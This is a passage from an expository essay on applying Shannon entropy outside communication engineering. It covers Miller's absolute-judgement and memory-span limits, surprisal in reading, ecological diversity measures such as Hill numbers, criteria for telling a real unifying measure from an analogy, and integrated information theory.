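Miller applied the bit to two kinds of experiment, and it worked for only one of them. The first kind is absolute judgement, in which a person hears or sees one stimulus at a time and identifies it from a known set. Irwin Pollack played listeners tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles a second, each with its own number. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with fourteen they made many mistakes. As the number of tones grew, the mutual information between tone and answer rose to about 2.5 bits, the amount that identifying six tones without error would give, and levelled off.

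Miller collected similar ceilings for other senses.

| Judgement | Ceiling in bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 10 |

Over all the qualities he considered, the mean was 2.6 bits with a standard deviation of 0.6. The ceiling for pitch did not come simply from tones being too close together. Widening the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 hardly changed it, and people who could name five high tones in one series and five low tones in another could not name all ten when the series were combined. (People with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones, which Miller said he did not know how to explain.)

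Miller called these limits channel capacities, but Shannon's theorem guarantees rare errors below capacity only when a suitable code is used. Pollack's listeners had no code, and they often confused tones even when there were only five. The figure of six categories was converted from bits, and it does not mean that listeners can name six tones without error.

When listeners judged several qualities of a sound at once, they transmitted less information than the sum of the limits for each quality. Pitch and loudness together would have given 4.8 bits if listeners had judged them independently, but Pollack measured 3.1. When six qualities varied at once, listeners transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 categories, while judging each quality less precisely.

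The second kind of experiment measures memory span, the longest list a person can repeat after hearing it once. Miller had expected information to limit memory span too. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in total. If 23 bits were the limit, people could repeat only two or three words drawn from a list of 1,000, at about 10 bits each, but 23 binary digits, at 1 bit each.

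J. R. M. Hayes tested this prediction and found a memory span of about nine binary digits and about five words. The number of items nearly halved, but the information per item rose tenfold, so the total information retained rose from 9 bits to about 50. Pollack repeated the experiment more elaborately and got essentially the same result. Miller concluded that the amount of information limits absolute judgement, while the number of items, which he called chunks, limits memory.

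The distinction matters in practice because people can learn to make larger chunks. Sidney Smith trained himself to hear binary digits in groups and rename each group, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. He could remember twelve digits from 0 to 7, each standing for three binary digits, so he could repeat 36 binary digits. With groups of four or five he reached about 40. The training did not change the source, so the entropy per binary digit stayed the same.

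A chunk is harder to define than a bit. Miller admitted that a span of five words could equally be called a span of fifteen speech sounds. What counts as one chunk depends on what the person has learned, so an experimenter needs evidence about the person as well as the probabilities of the list. According to *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015), rather little research on the numerical limit of working memory followed for about 40 years after Miller's article.

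### The dispute over how far the theory reached

In the same year as Miller's article, Shannon (1956) complained in *The Bandwagon* that the importance given to information theory had perhaps outgrown its accomplishments. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, and thought some results were already quite promising. But he objected to treating an application as a matter of translating words. The core of the theory is a branch of mathematics, in which theorems follow from assumptions, and its basic results were aimed in a specific direction that might not suit psychology.

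Shannon's example was the ideal decoder, a receiver that recovers messages as well as the noise allows. If people sometimes behave like one, he wrote, this is "an experimental and not a mathematical fact", and researchers have to test it in a wide variety of situations. The reaction-time experiments illustrate his point, since Hick could not have derived from a theorem that choosing a key takes longer with more lamps, nor could Leonard have derived that the effect nearly vanishes when the signals are vibrations.

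Warren Weaver had encouraged much wider use of Shannon's theory. Anta (2023), in *Information, meaning and physics*, considers Weaver's introduction decisive for the theory's immediate impact on other sciences. Kline (2004), in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?*, reports that many researchers who applied the theory to meaning drew on Weaver's claim that his three levels of communication overlap. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, went further and equated the amount of information in a message with its "amount of meaning" in a popular book.

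Some of those who worked with the theory had reservations. Henry Quastler, who edited a volume on information theory in psychology in 1955, found it "frustrating and elusive". It seemed at first to answer whatever problem one had, but then did not work out so easily. Colin Cherry, an electrical engineer in London, had heard of entropies of languages, social systems and economic systems, and of entropy's use in "method-starved studies". He thought some of these applications valid, but insisted that entropy is a mathematical concept with clear rules for its use. In 1961 John Pierce, an engineer and colleague of Shannon's, called much of the work in psychology "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas", in a passage reprinted by Mind Hacks' *Information theory and psychology* (2016).

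The field's name made these arguments harder to settle. In Britain, "information theory" also covered the study of scientific measurement, for which the physicists Dennis Gabor and Donald MacKay had their own measures. MacKay tried to combine these with Shannon's in a single theory, but it did not catch on. Kline finds that researchers ended the disputes by separating the different meanings of "information" instead of agreeing on one.

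### Stimuli as interchangeable labels

Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist who had learned information theory at a weekly seminar at MIT in the early 1950s, asked in 2003 why so little of it was left in psychology apart from the word "bit". He agreed with Laming that experiments seldom involve the long strings of signals that capacity requires. But he thought the main reason was that entropy treats the possible outcomes as interchangeable labels, while the stimuli in most psychological experiments are related to one another. For example, a tone of 70 decibels is closer to one of 72 than to one of 86.

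Mutual information does not measure how far wrong answers are from the right ones. In a set of judgements that Laming reproduces, listeners identified tones at ten levels from 68 to 86 decibels, in steps of 2. They were right in 52 per cent of 1,720 judgements, and in 85 per cent of the errors they chose a neighbouring level. The mutual information between tone and answer was 1.65 bits. If the names of the answers were shuffled, so that every "70" became "84", every "76" became "68", and so on, hardly any answer would be near the right level. The mutual information would still be 1.65 bits, because the formula uses only how often each tone and each answer occur together.

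An engineer can ignore the shuffle, since a receiver who knows about it can undo it. For a psychologist, the fact that people confuse neighbouring tones is one of the main things to explain. Luce also pointed out that a listener's errors on two successive tones are strongly correlated when the tones are close in loudness or pitch, and that the correlation is about zero when they are far apart. He allowed an exception for experiments with only two stimuli, where there is little structure to lose. Psychologists have long used signal detection, a successful statistical theory, for those experiments.

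The same blindness to structure was what allowed Miller to compare salt with pitch, so it is an advantage for some questions. Shannon had also provided a way to put structure back. In the part of his theory now called rate-distortion theory, the designer assigns a cost d(x,y) to receiving y when x was sent, and asks how low the average cost can be for a given number of bits. In 2018 Chris Sims applied this to perception. A system that keeps the average cost as low as its capacity allows gives the answer y to the stimulus x with a probability proportional to

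p(y) e^(-θd(x,y)),

where p(y) is how often it gives that answer overall and θ is larger when the capacity is larger. Costly confusions become exponentially rare, which resembles the way people generalize from one stimulus to similar ones. This answers Luce's objection in principle, but the structure is now in the cost function, and no entropy supplies that. Researchers have to find it by studying how people hear or see.

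Nelson, in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, also attributes the decline to psychologists' trouble connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes are. A coin toss for a penny and a coin toss for a house both have an entropy of 1 bit.

### Surprisal and reading time

Information measures returned to psychology through the study of reading, where researchers use the surprisal of each word instead of an average over a whole source. John Hale proposed in 2001 that a word is harder to process the less probable it is given the words before it. Roger Levy gave a reason in 2008. Suppose a reader assigns probabilities to the possible interpretations of a sentence, and the next word had a probability of 1/8. The word rules out interpretations that together had a probability of 7/8, and each remaining interpretation becomes eight times as probable. The relative entropy between the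 reader's new and old distributions is then log 8, or 3 bits, which equals the word's surprisal. Surprisal therefore measures how much the word forces the reader to revise their interpretation. It is a hypothesis that the time this takes is proportional to the size of the revision, and Shannon said that hypotheses of this kind needed testing.

The main alternative is that readers prepare for likely words, so that reading time falls in proportion to probability itself. Raising a word's probability from 1/1,000 to 1/500 should then save almost no time, while raising it from 1/4 to 1/2 should save much more. If reading time depends on surprisal instead, both changes should save the same time, because each removes 1 bit. In 2024 Cory Shain and colleagues compared the two accounts using six sets of reading data and probabilities from several language models, and found more support for surprisal.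 Ethan Wilcox and colleagues had found in 2023 that surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages from five language families.

Surprisal avoids part of Luce's objection, because the grammar and meaning of the earlier words affect the probabilities. But the probabilities have to come from a model, and better text prediction does not always mean better prediction of reading times. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that the larger language models they tested fit human reading times worse than the smaller ones, partly because the larger models underestimated how surprising rare words are to people.

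In 2024 Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues tested whether surprisal in bits converts to reading time in milliseconds at the same rate across different sentences. They collected reading times from 2,000 people and estimated the rate from ordinary sentences. They then applied it to sentences that mislead the reader about their grammar, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Surprisal greatly underestimated how much these sentences slowed people down, and it did not correctly predict which constructions would be hardest.

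## Ecology: from a single diversity index to a family of measures

Ecologists took up entropy in the 1950s, the same decade as psychologists, to measure the variety of species in a community. Entropy takes account of both the number of species and their shares, while the most obvious measure, a count of species, ignores the shares. Two woods can have equal numbers of trees and of species and still differ greatly, if one species makes up nearly all of the first while the species in the second are evenly mixed.

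Robert MacArthur used Shannon entropy in 1955 to measure the stability of food webs. Hurlbert wrote in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971) that MacArthur admitted his reason for using it was arbitrary. Ramón Margalef proposed similar indices in 1958, and entropy became the most widely used measure of diversity. With entropy, the diversity of genera and the average diversity of species within each genus add up to total species diversity, as the chain rule requires.

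### Hurlbert's objection

By 1971, Hurlbert thought ecologists had defined "species diversity" in so many ways that the term conveyed only "something to do with community structure". Nobody had explained what a number of bits per individual meant for the animals and plants. He doubted the comparison between individuals in a community and letters on a page. Infinitely many formulas besides Shannon's also give their lowest value when there is only one species and their highest when every individual belongs to a different one. Since these formulas can rank the same communities in opposite orders, he concluded that communities can't be ranked on a single scale of diversity.

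Hurlbert recommended measuring quantities with a direct biological meaning instead. One is the chance that two individuals who meet at random belong to different species, which in a large community is 1 - Σp². It is 0.50 for two equally common species, 0.90 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. This chance matters to an insect looking for its host plant, and perhaps to trees that rely on the wind to carry pollen to their own kind. Hurlbert noted that wind pollination is conspicuously absent from tropical rainforests, where the chance is high, although he said that leaves blocking the wind all year might also explain it.

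Another of Hurlbert's measures is the number of species an animal can expect to meet, which depends on how far it travels. Suppose that in community X one species makes up 50 per cent of the individuals and fifty others make up 1 per cent each, while community Y has ten equally common species. By his formula, an animal that travels little and meets ten individuals at random will encounter about 5.8 species in X and 6.5 in Y. An animal that travels farther and meets twenty will encounter about 10.1 in X and 8.8 in Y, so the ranking of the two communities reverses.

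### The effective number of species

Jost replied in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that diversity does have a meaning, but that ecologists had confused it with its indices. The radius of a sphere is an index of its volume, but an engineer who uses the radius in place of the volume in an equation will get dangerously wrong answers. Similarly, entropy in bits is not a number of species but the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a specimen with the most efficient key.

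Jost expects biologists to agree that a community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight. Their entropies are 4 and 3 bits, so entropy does not double. To find the diversity of any other community, he asks how many equally common species would give the same value of the index. Ecologists call this the effective number of species. When the index is entropy H in nats (calculated with natural logarithms), the effective number is exp(H). The wood with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an effective number of 3.36, so it is slightly more diverse than a wood with three equally common species.

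The conversion makes a large difference when diversity is high. If a community of a million equally common species loses half of them, entropy falls only 5 per cent, from 13.8 to 13.1 nats, while the effective number falls from 1,000,000 to 500,000. Jost also considers researchers who measure an entropy of 4.5 nats before a treatment and 4.1 after it. The effective number of species falls from 90 to 60, though the researchers would probably call the drop in entropy small.

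Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, adapts Jost's example of a lawsuit over an oil company's plan that would destroy all wildlife on eight of sixteen equal-sized islands. No two islands share a species, and each has an effective number of 4 species, so the group's effective number would fall from 64 to 32. Its entropy would fall from log 64 to log 32, which is 83 per cent of the original value. The company's lawyers can therefore claim that 83 per cent of the diversity will survive, and the environmentalists' lawyers can claim just as truthfully that the threatened islands hold 83 per cent of it. Measured by effective number, half the diversity will survive and the threatened islands hold the other half.

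Unconverted indices can also make different communities look alike. Jost reanalysed a survey of butterflies in the canopy and understorey of a South American rainforest, where an average species was more than 30 times as common in one layer as in the other. When the index was the chance that two individuals differ in species, the average layer's index was 95 per cent of the whole forest's, which suggests that the layers are nearly the same. After conversion to effective numbers, the average layer had 59 per cent of the forest's diversity. Two equally weighted layers with no species in common would average 50 per cent.

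### Hill numbers and the reversal of a ranking

Conversion puts the indices into the same unit, but they can still disagree. Hurlbert's chance of meeting a different species converts to 1/Σp², which is usually not equal to exp(H). (Hurlbert had given this conversion himself, and hoped that ecologists would spare it the label of diversity.) In 1973 Mark Hill showed that both belong to one family, along with the plain count of species. Ecologists now call its members Hill numbers,

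D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1-q)),

where q is the order. At order 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is exp(H). Hill numbers are the exponentials of the Rényi entropies, and at every order they give the value n to a community of n equally common species. They also double when an ecologist divides every species into two equal groups, such as males and females, and counts each group as a species.

Leinster explains diversity as the average rarity of an individual, where the rarity of a species with share p is 1/p. The order determines the kind of average. In X, half the individuals have a rarity of 2 and the other half a rarity of 100. In Y, every individual has a rarity of 10, so every kind of average gives 10.

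| Order | Kind of average | Community X | Community Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arithmetic mean | 51 | 10 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 14.1 | 10 |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 3.9 | 10 |
| Infinite | Smallest value | 2 | 10 |

Community X is more diverse than Y at orders below about 1.2, and less diverse at higher orders. The ranking depends on how much weight rare species are given. Someone who considers every species precious will prefer a low order, while someone interested in the balance among common species will prefer a high one, and Leinster regards neither view as wrong. The choice of order can change the measured diversity drastically. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99 per cent of great apes are human, so the effective number of species is 8 at order 0 and barely more than 1 at order 1.

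A graph of D_q against q is a diversity profile. It is flat when all species are equally common and falls steeply when a few dominate. Jost gives the example of a community whose diversity is 100 species at order 0, 50 at order 1 and 30 at order 2. As with the entropy curves of two keys, we can rank two communities by their profiles only if the profiles do not cross, and the profiles of X and Y cross. Leinster proves that a complete profile determines the list of shares, so it is more a restatement of the shares than a summary.

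### Species that resemble one another

Hill numbers ignore how much species differ. Leinster (2008), in *Entropy, Diversity and Cardinality (Part 1)*, compares an ecosystem of half snails and half slugs with one of half snails and half bats. The second seems more diverse, but both have a Hill number of 2 at every order. Luce had raised a similar objection to entropy in psychology.

Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a remedy in 2012. An ecologist first gives each pair of species i and j a similarity Z_ij, from 0 for species with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. For each species, the ecologist then calculates (Zp)_i, the average similarity between one of its members and an individual picked at random from the community. This average takes the place of the share in the definition of rarity, and the diversity becomes

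D_q = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q-1))^(1/(1-q)).

If snails and slugs have a similarity of 0.8, the average similarity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 for both species, and the effective number is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If snails and bats have a similarity of 0, their effective number is still 2. The formula gives the ordinary Hill numbers whenever every pair of different species has a similarity of 0.

Accounting for similarity can also undo the reversal between X and Y. Suppose the fifty rare species in X are close relatives, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0 to the dominant species, while the species in Y all have a similarity of 0 to one another. X then has an effective number between 2 and 2.11 at every order, far below Y's 10. But this result depends entirely on the similarities, which somebody has to derive from genes, evolutionary history or physical traits, just as somebody using rate-distortion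 theory has to specify how serious it is to confuse two sounds.

Measures that use similarity can remove the need to divide organisms into species. Biologists have isolated and classified only a fraction of the microbes in the human gut, so they sort DNA sequences into artificial species with clustering methods that Leinster calls somewhat arbitrary. They can skip this step by using the similarities between the sequences directly.

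The orders also give more consistent results than the comparison of X and Y suggests. Leinster reports that, for any fixed set of species with known distances between them, some mix of abundances maximizes diversity at every order at once. When the species have nothing in common, this mix has equal shares of every species.

### What the axioms settle

Leinster proves that, among diversity measures that depend only on the species' shares, the Hill numbers are the only ones with certain natural properties. The result does not determine which order of Hill number to use.

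For every Hill number, the diversity of a group of islands with no shared species depends only on the islands' relative sizes and individual diversities. This property rules out some mixtures of orders, such as the geometric mean of D_0 and D_2. That mean doubles correctly when every species splits in two, but its value for the group can't be calculated from the islands' relative sizes and its values for the separate islands.

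Each order combines the islands differently. Suppose one of two equally large islands has 45 equally common species and the other has 5. The pair's effective number of species is 50 at order 0, 30 at order 1 and 18 at order 2. The order 1 value is 2 × √(45 × 5), twice the geometric mean of the two islands' diversities. Leinster shows that exp(H) is the only continuous measure that combines parts in this way and gives the value n to n equally common species.

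This requirement is Shannon's chain rule in different units. The space needed to store digits gives a general reason for the rule, but an ecologist comparing islands has no equally general reason to adopt it.

The axioms also don't specify what the shares are shares of. An ecologist can count individuals or weigh them, and Leinster points out that by weight an ant counts for less than an antelope. Diversity of any order depends only on the shares, so it doesn't reflect total abundance. If half of a well-mixed forest burns down, or a patient loses 90 per cent of their gut bacteria evenly across species, the diversity stays the same. The shares also don't show how much a species affects the others. Hurlbert gives the example of the fungus that causes chestnut blight, which had very low productivity in the forests of the eastern United States but a major influence on them.

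### Current practice and the case for a single index

In *From metrics to meaning*, Newman and Peres-Neto describe Hill numbers as a widely accepted way of unifying the common indices. Hill numbers are also used for more than counting animals and plants. Leinster cites a 2012 study that used them to compare the diversity of antimicrobial resistance in *Salmonella* from animals and from people, and concluded that the animals were unlikely to be the main source of resistance in people.

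Ecologists seem to agree more on the family of measures and its unit than on reporting whole profiles. In 2020 Leinster still counted plain Shannon entropy among the most common measures, and Newman and Peres-Neto note that researchers may justify using it simply by saying that it is common. Policy is no more settled, since the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework of 2022 calls for action in areas "of high biodiversity importance" but acknowledges that these areas have no single definition.

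Defenders of a single index usually choose order 1, exp(H). Jost argues that lower orders favour rare species and higher orders favour common ones, while exp(H) weighs every species exactly by its share. For this reason, Jost and González-Oreja call it the most useful measure of diversity in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica* (2012). Jost also thinks biologists would have discovered it even without information theory.

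This argument is weaker than it looks, because every Hill number is an average of rarity in which each species is weighted by its share. The orders differ only in the kind of average. Order 1 is neutral if one already accepts the geometric mean, or equivalently the logarithm, but Newman and Peres-Neto regard the logarithm as itself a value judgement.

Jost has a better argument for ecologists dividing a region's diversity into the diversity within communities and the differences between them. At order 1 the two parts are independent, and their product is the region's diversity, even when the communities have unequal weights. He found several competing definitions of within-community diversity for the index behind order 2, and advised against using that index to divide diversity when the weights are unequal.

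The count of species is very sensitive to sample size, because even a large sample can miss many rare species. Simpson's index, 1 - Σp², has an unbiased estimator, as Leinster notes, so an ecologist with a small sample has a practical reason to prefer order 2.

The choice of q can be a scientific decision when the question is biological. An ecologist studying how often an insect meets the wrong plant, for example, has a scientific reason to use order 2. Newman and Peres-Neto's claim that the choice is "not a scientific decision" is therefore too strong, but it holds for a conservation planner who can protect only one of X and Y, because no survey of the two communities can determine how much fifty rare species are worth.

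## Tests that tell a unifying measure from an analogy

Shannon's formula gives a number for a telegraph line, a gas, a set of tones and a woodland, but an engineer can conclude much more from that number than an ecologist can. The successes and failures in these fields suggest six tests for any proposed unifying measure.

1. Inputs: researchers can fix what goes into the measure in each domain without choosing it to suit the result.
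2. Theorem: a theorem or law gives the measure an operational meaning, and a converse shows that no method can do better.
3. Limits: its users state the conditions under which it works and know what goes wrong outside them.
4. Exchange rate: a law converts its value into something that people measure independently.
5. Interchangeability: systems with equal values can replace one another for the questions asked, and no reasonable variant of the measure reverses their ranking.
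6. New prediction: the unified account predicts something that its component theories do not.

Entropy passes all six tests for long messages from a well-behaved source, but fails at least one in most other settings. Failing a test therefore doesn't make a measure useless, but it limits what we can infer from its value.

### From resemblance to theorem

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse contrasted formal analogies, such as the one between a swinging pendulum and a circuit with an oscillating current, with material ones. In a material analogy, the two systems have similar properties connected by similar causes. For example, the echoes, loudness and pitch of sound resemble the reflections, brightness and colour of light. Hesse used the term "neutral analogy" for features not yet confirmed or ruled out in the second system. These features are a source of both new ideas and mistakes. Sound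 needs a medium such as air, so nineteenth-century physicists expected light to need one too, but they never found it.

Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, argues that scientists can often apply a formal template in a new field without relying on that field's resemblance to the old one. A formal template is an equation or model with no subject matter of its own. Many templates follow from a list of assumptions, and scientists can check directly whether those assumptions hold in the new field.

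One of his examples began with Vito Volterra's attempt to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the upper Adriatic towards the end of the First World War, when there was less fishing. Volterra assumed that prey left alone multiply in proportion to their number and that predators left alone die off in proportion to theirs. He also assumed that more predators slow the growth of the prey, and more prey slow the decline of the predators. Under these assumptions, the two populations rise and fall in turn. In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin obtained equations of the same form for employment and the share of wages in national income. High employment makes labour scarce and raises wages, which cuts profits and investment, and employment falls again.

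An economist can check Goodwin's assumptions without knowing anything about the fish that Volterra modelled. Humphreys points out that economics took less from biology than it seems. Goodwin derived his equations from economics, and their coefficients depend on other economic variables, while Volterra's are constants. Economists could mainly borrow methods for solving the equations.

The theorem test follows from this. A theorem has explicit assumptions, so a researcher in a new field can check them and keep the conclusion if they hold. The converse matters because, without one, a number may describe only a particular method. For example, the average length for the biased coin coded in pairs describes only that code, while the entropy is a property of the coin itself because no code can average fewer digits.

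A theorem about probabilities is little help if the researcher can pick the probabilities. Humphreys argues that all the empirical content of an application lies in the mapping between the template and the world. The same growing network can represent articles that cite one another or people who meet on a given day. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so checking it can't reveal a bad mapping. Suppose a pond holds 90 minnows and 10 pike, and each pike weighs as much as nine minnows. The pond's entropy is 0.469 bit if an ecologist counts the fish and 1 bit if the ecologist weighs them. Either choice can be sound unless the ecologist makes it after seeing which answer is more convenient. Researchers can make different choices and still pass the inputs test. Jaynes's two physicists assign different entropies to the same argon, and both pass because their equipment determines the choice.

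Scientists often don't check whether a template's conditions hold. In one popular template, each new node in a network links to an existing node with a probability proportional to the number of links it already has. A few nodes end up with very many links, in a pattern known as a power law. Sidney Redner tested the assumption on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review* and confirmed it for papers with up to a hundred citations. People have also applied the template to the World Wide Web, but Humphreys finds no conclusive evidence that it is the right one there. Other processes also produce power laws, so finding one in the data isn't enough to show that the template applies.

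Fields that borrow equations also borrow the concepts that come with them, which makes the conditions easier to forget. In *Model templates*, Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023) count as part of a template its mathematics, the kinds of things it describes, its typical behaviour, its central concepts and the questions people use it to ask. If they are right, this helps explain why the psychologists who borrowed mutual information also borrowed the phrase "channel capacity" without its conditions.

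### When a number can stand in for something

Measurement theory is the study of when a number represents something. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) finds that the evaluation of AI systems rarely addresses this question, and recommends starting from the representational theory of measurement. In that theory, measurement begins with observable relations between objects, and a number is a measurement if it reflects those relations. On a pan balance, one body can outweigh another, and two bodies in the same pan act like a single heavier one. The order of masses reflects the first fact, and their addition reflects the second. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness reflects only which minerals scratch which, so diamond, at 10, is harder than apatite, at 5, but the scale gives no reason to call it twice as hard. The oil company's lawyers in Leinster's example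 made a similar mistake when they treated 83 per cent of a logarithm as 83 per cent of the wildlife.

A measure passes the interchangeability test if any two things to which it gives the same value are interchangeable for every question it is supposed to settle. Weight passes because two bodies that balance each other are interchangeable in every later weighing. A key with a factory default can have the same Shannon entropy as a uniform 65-bit key. The two are then interchangeable for planning storage, but not for assessing the risk of an attack.

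The second half of the test concerns reasonable variants of the measure, meaning those that meet every requirement its supporters have given for it. This rules out formulas that a critic invents just to cause trouble. If two reasonable variants give opposite rankings of two systems, as Hill numbers of different orders do for some pairs of habitats, the ranking depends on a choice that the requirements don't determine.

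One test is whether a conversion factor ties the measure to something outside its own theory. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell calculated how fast an electromagnetic disturbance should travel, using a constant that Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had obtained from electrical experiments. He got about 311,000 kilometres a second, close to the speed of about 315,000 that Hippolyte Fizeau had measured for light. Maxwell noted that the electrical experiment had used light only to see the instruments, so its result didn't depend on any measurement of light.

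Putting several measures under one name is a much weaker form of unification. MacKay's combined theory of information, as Anta describes it, had three measures. Ronald Fisher's came from the reciprocal of a variance, and MacKay named its unit the metron. Gabor's counted logons, the smallest units of a signal in frequency and time. MacKay called Shannon's measure "selective information". Grouping the three under a common name doesn't provide a way to convert metrons into bits.

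### Whether unification counts as evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory gains anything by unifying. Philip Kitcher held that to explain is to unify, which scientists do by using a few patterns of argument repeatedly to derive many conclusions. He added that the patterns must be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can go into them. Otherwise the best unifier would be the argument that God wants something to be so and whatever God wants is so, which can yield any conclusion.

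Morrison (2000), in *Unifying Scientific Theories*, argues that unification and explanation often have little to do with each other. According to *Notes to The Unity of Science*, she holds that explanatory understanding really comes from causal mechanisms. Her chapter *Maxwell's Unification of Electromagnetism and Optics* (2000) adds that unifying power gave physicists little reason to accept Maxwell's theory. Even Maxwell didn't present it as evidence, and physicists on the Continent didn't adopt the theory until 15 years after his *Treatise* of 1873. A review of her book, *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories* (2001), replies that unification is usually claimed to favour one theory over another when all else is equal, and that nobody thinks it is enough for acceptance. The review also argues that Maxwell's theory had no rival that covered the same phenomena without unifying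 them.

Morrison distinguishes reductive unification, which shows that two classes of phenomena are really one kind of thing, from synthetic unification, which describes both in a single framework. Maxwell's equations are a synthetic unification because they connect electric and magnetic fields but keep them separate. Einstein's relativity reduced the two fields to one by showing that the split between them depends on the observer's motion. The Rényi entropies are a synthetic unification, since one formula covers them all but Shannon entropy and min-entropy still measure different things.

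Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, gives a precise sense in which some unification does count as evidence, and it turns out to be an information measure. The information that a fact p gives about a fact q is

I(q,p) = log (P(q|p)/P(q)),

and averaging this over all the possible facts gives mutual information. A hypothesis h unifies two facts to the extent that they give more information about each other if h is true,

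U = I(q,p given h) - I(q,p).

Myrvold proves that the support the two facts together give to h is the support from each one alone plus U.

His first example is the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Mars takes 1.88 years to travel round the zodiac, and every 2.14 years it appears to move backwards for a while. In a bare version of Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, these numbers are unrelated, because the backward motion comes from an extra circle whose speed the astronomer can set freely. In Copernicus's system, Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, which happens every 1.88/0.88 = 2.14 years.

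Suppose that, before the observation, an astronomer had considered 16 values equally likely for each number. The pair of numbers had a probability of 1/256 under the bare Ptolemaic system and 1/16 under the Copernican one. The observation shifts the odds towards Copernicus by a factor of 16, or 4 bits, which is the information that each number gives about the other in his system. Ptolemy's full system did include the link with the sun, as an additional condition. Myrvold answers that a theory with an additional condition should start out less probable than the bare version. If 16 such conditions had seemed equally plausible, adding the right one would lower the theory's starting probability by the same factor of 16, or 4 bits.

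In *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2022), Myrvold argues that no other kind of unification adds support, and that tracing several facts to a common origin doesn't help by itself. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid disagree in *Unification and Surprise*. They argue that discovering a unified theory is itself evidence, but only if scientists had good reason to doubt that one existed. Conspiracy theorists also trace many facts to a common origin, but their success isn't surprising and shouldn't persuade anyone, because a determined theorist can do that with almost any set of facts.

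Both accounts support testing a measure by whether it leads to new predictions. Researchers can calculate -Σ p log p for any list of shares that add up to 1, so using the formula in two fields doesn't by itself make facts in one informative about facts in the other. Landauer's principle does connect the facts, because it combines Shannon's theory of information with Clausius's theory of heat to predict something neither covers alone, the least heat that erasing a bit must release. Experiments agree with the prediction.

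### Whether the tests are too strict

A defender of a new measure can object that hardly any young science would pass the theorem test. People used thermometers for about two centuries before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature in 1848 without reference to any particular substance. Someone who applied the test in 1700 would have rejected the thermometer.

The objection is fair for the tests for a theorem and an exchange rate, which may take generations to pass, but other tests can be used much earlier. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them to different densities, so he preferred air. He didn't need a theory of heat to do this, and supporters of a new measure can compare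 its variants in the same way as soon as two exist.

A measure needs to pass only some of these tests if the researcher makes a modest claim for it. An index that passes the inputs test may be well worth using to compare similar systems. Presenting it as a full-coverage measure is a stronger claim, which physicists took centuries to establish for temperature and which a young field would also have to establish.

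Mass and temperature also do well on these tests, though neither is an information measure. This suggests that the tests, although drawn from the history of entropy, don't favour measures just for resembling it.

### Integrated information

In 2004 the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory, in which a single number, Φ (phi), is supposed to measure how conscious any physical system is, whether a person, a worm or a machine. The theory starts from axioms about experience, such as that every experience is specific, unified and definite, and turns each one into a requirement on the physical system. Because experience is unified, for example, the system as a whole must specify information that its parts do not specify separately.

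Suppose two switches exchange positions at every step, and all four starting arrangements are equally likely. The present state of the pair gives 2 bits of information about its previous state, enough to determine it completely, but the present position of one switch gives no information about its own previous position. Φ is therefore 2 bits by the formula that Tononi's group used in 2008. If each switch instead keeps its position, each gives 1 bit about its own past, the whole adds nothing to the sum of the two, and Φ is zero.

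The group has changed the formula several times. The 2004 version used a form of mutual information between two parts of the system, and the 2008 version used relative entropy. The 2014 version used the "earth mover's distance", which depends on how much probability has to move and how far, and the 2023 version uses a new quantity that the group calls intrinsic difference. Other researchers have devised versions that are easier to apply to data. One of these subtracts the information that the parts carry about their own pasts from the information that the whole carries about its past. If two switches keep their positions and always match, the result is 1 - 2, or -1 bit, and a negative amount of integration has no clear meaning.

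In 2019 Pedro Mediano, Anil Seth and Adam Barrett compared six candidate measures on simulated networks of eight nodes. No two agreed consistently, so Φ does badly on interchangeability. Tononi's group can reply that the later formulas correct the earlier ones, and that a proof published in 2020 shows that intrinsic difference is the only measure that meets three requirements. But that proof, like the one from Shannon's axioms, only singles out a formula. It doesn't show that the formula measures consciousness.

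The inputs are also a problem. Researchers applying the theory have to consider every subset of a system's parts, at every scale of description, and use the one with the most integrated information. This rule is fixed in advance, so it isn't arbitrary, but nobody can carry it out for a brain. Even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10^90 ways.

The best evidence for the theory comes from a substitute for Φ. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into a person's brain, record the electrical response and calculate an index of how well it compresses. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues found a cut-off on this index that separated conscious from unconscious states without error in 150 people who could report, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. This is impressive for a clinical test, but it doesn't establish a quantitative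 link between Φ and consciousness, because the index is a different quantity and rival theories also predict that a conscious brain will respond in a complex way.

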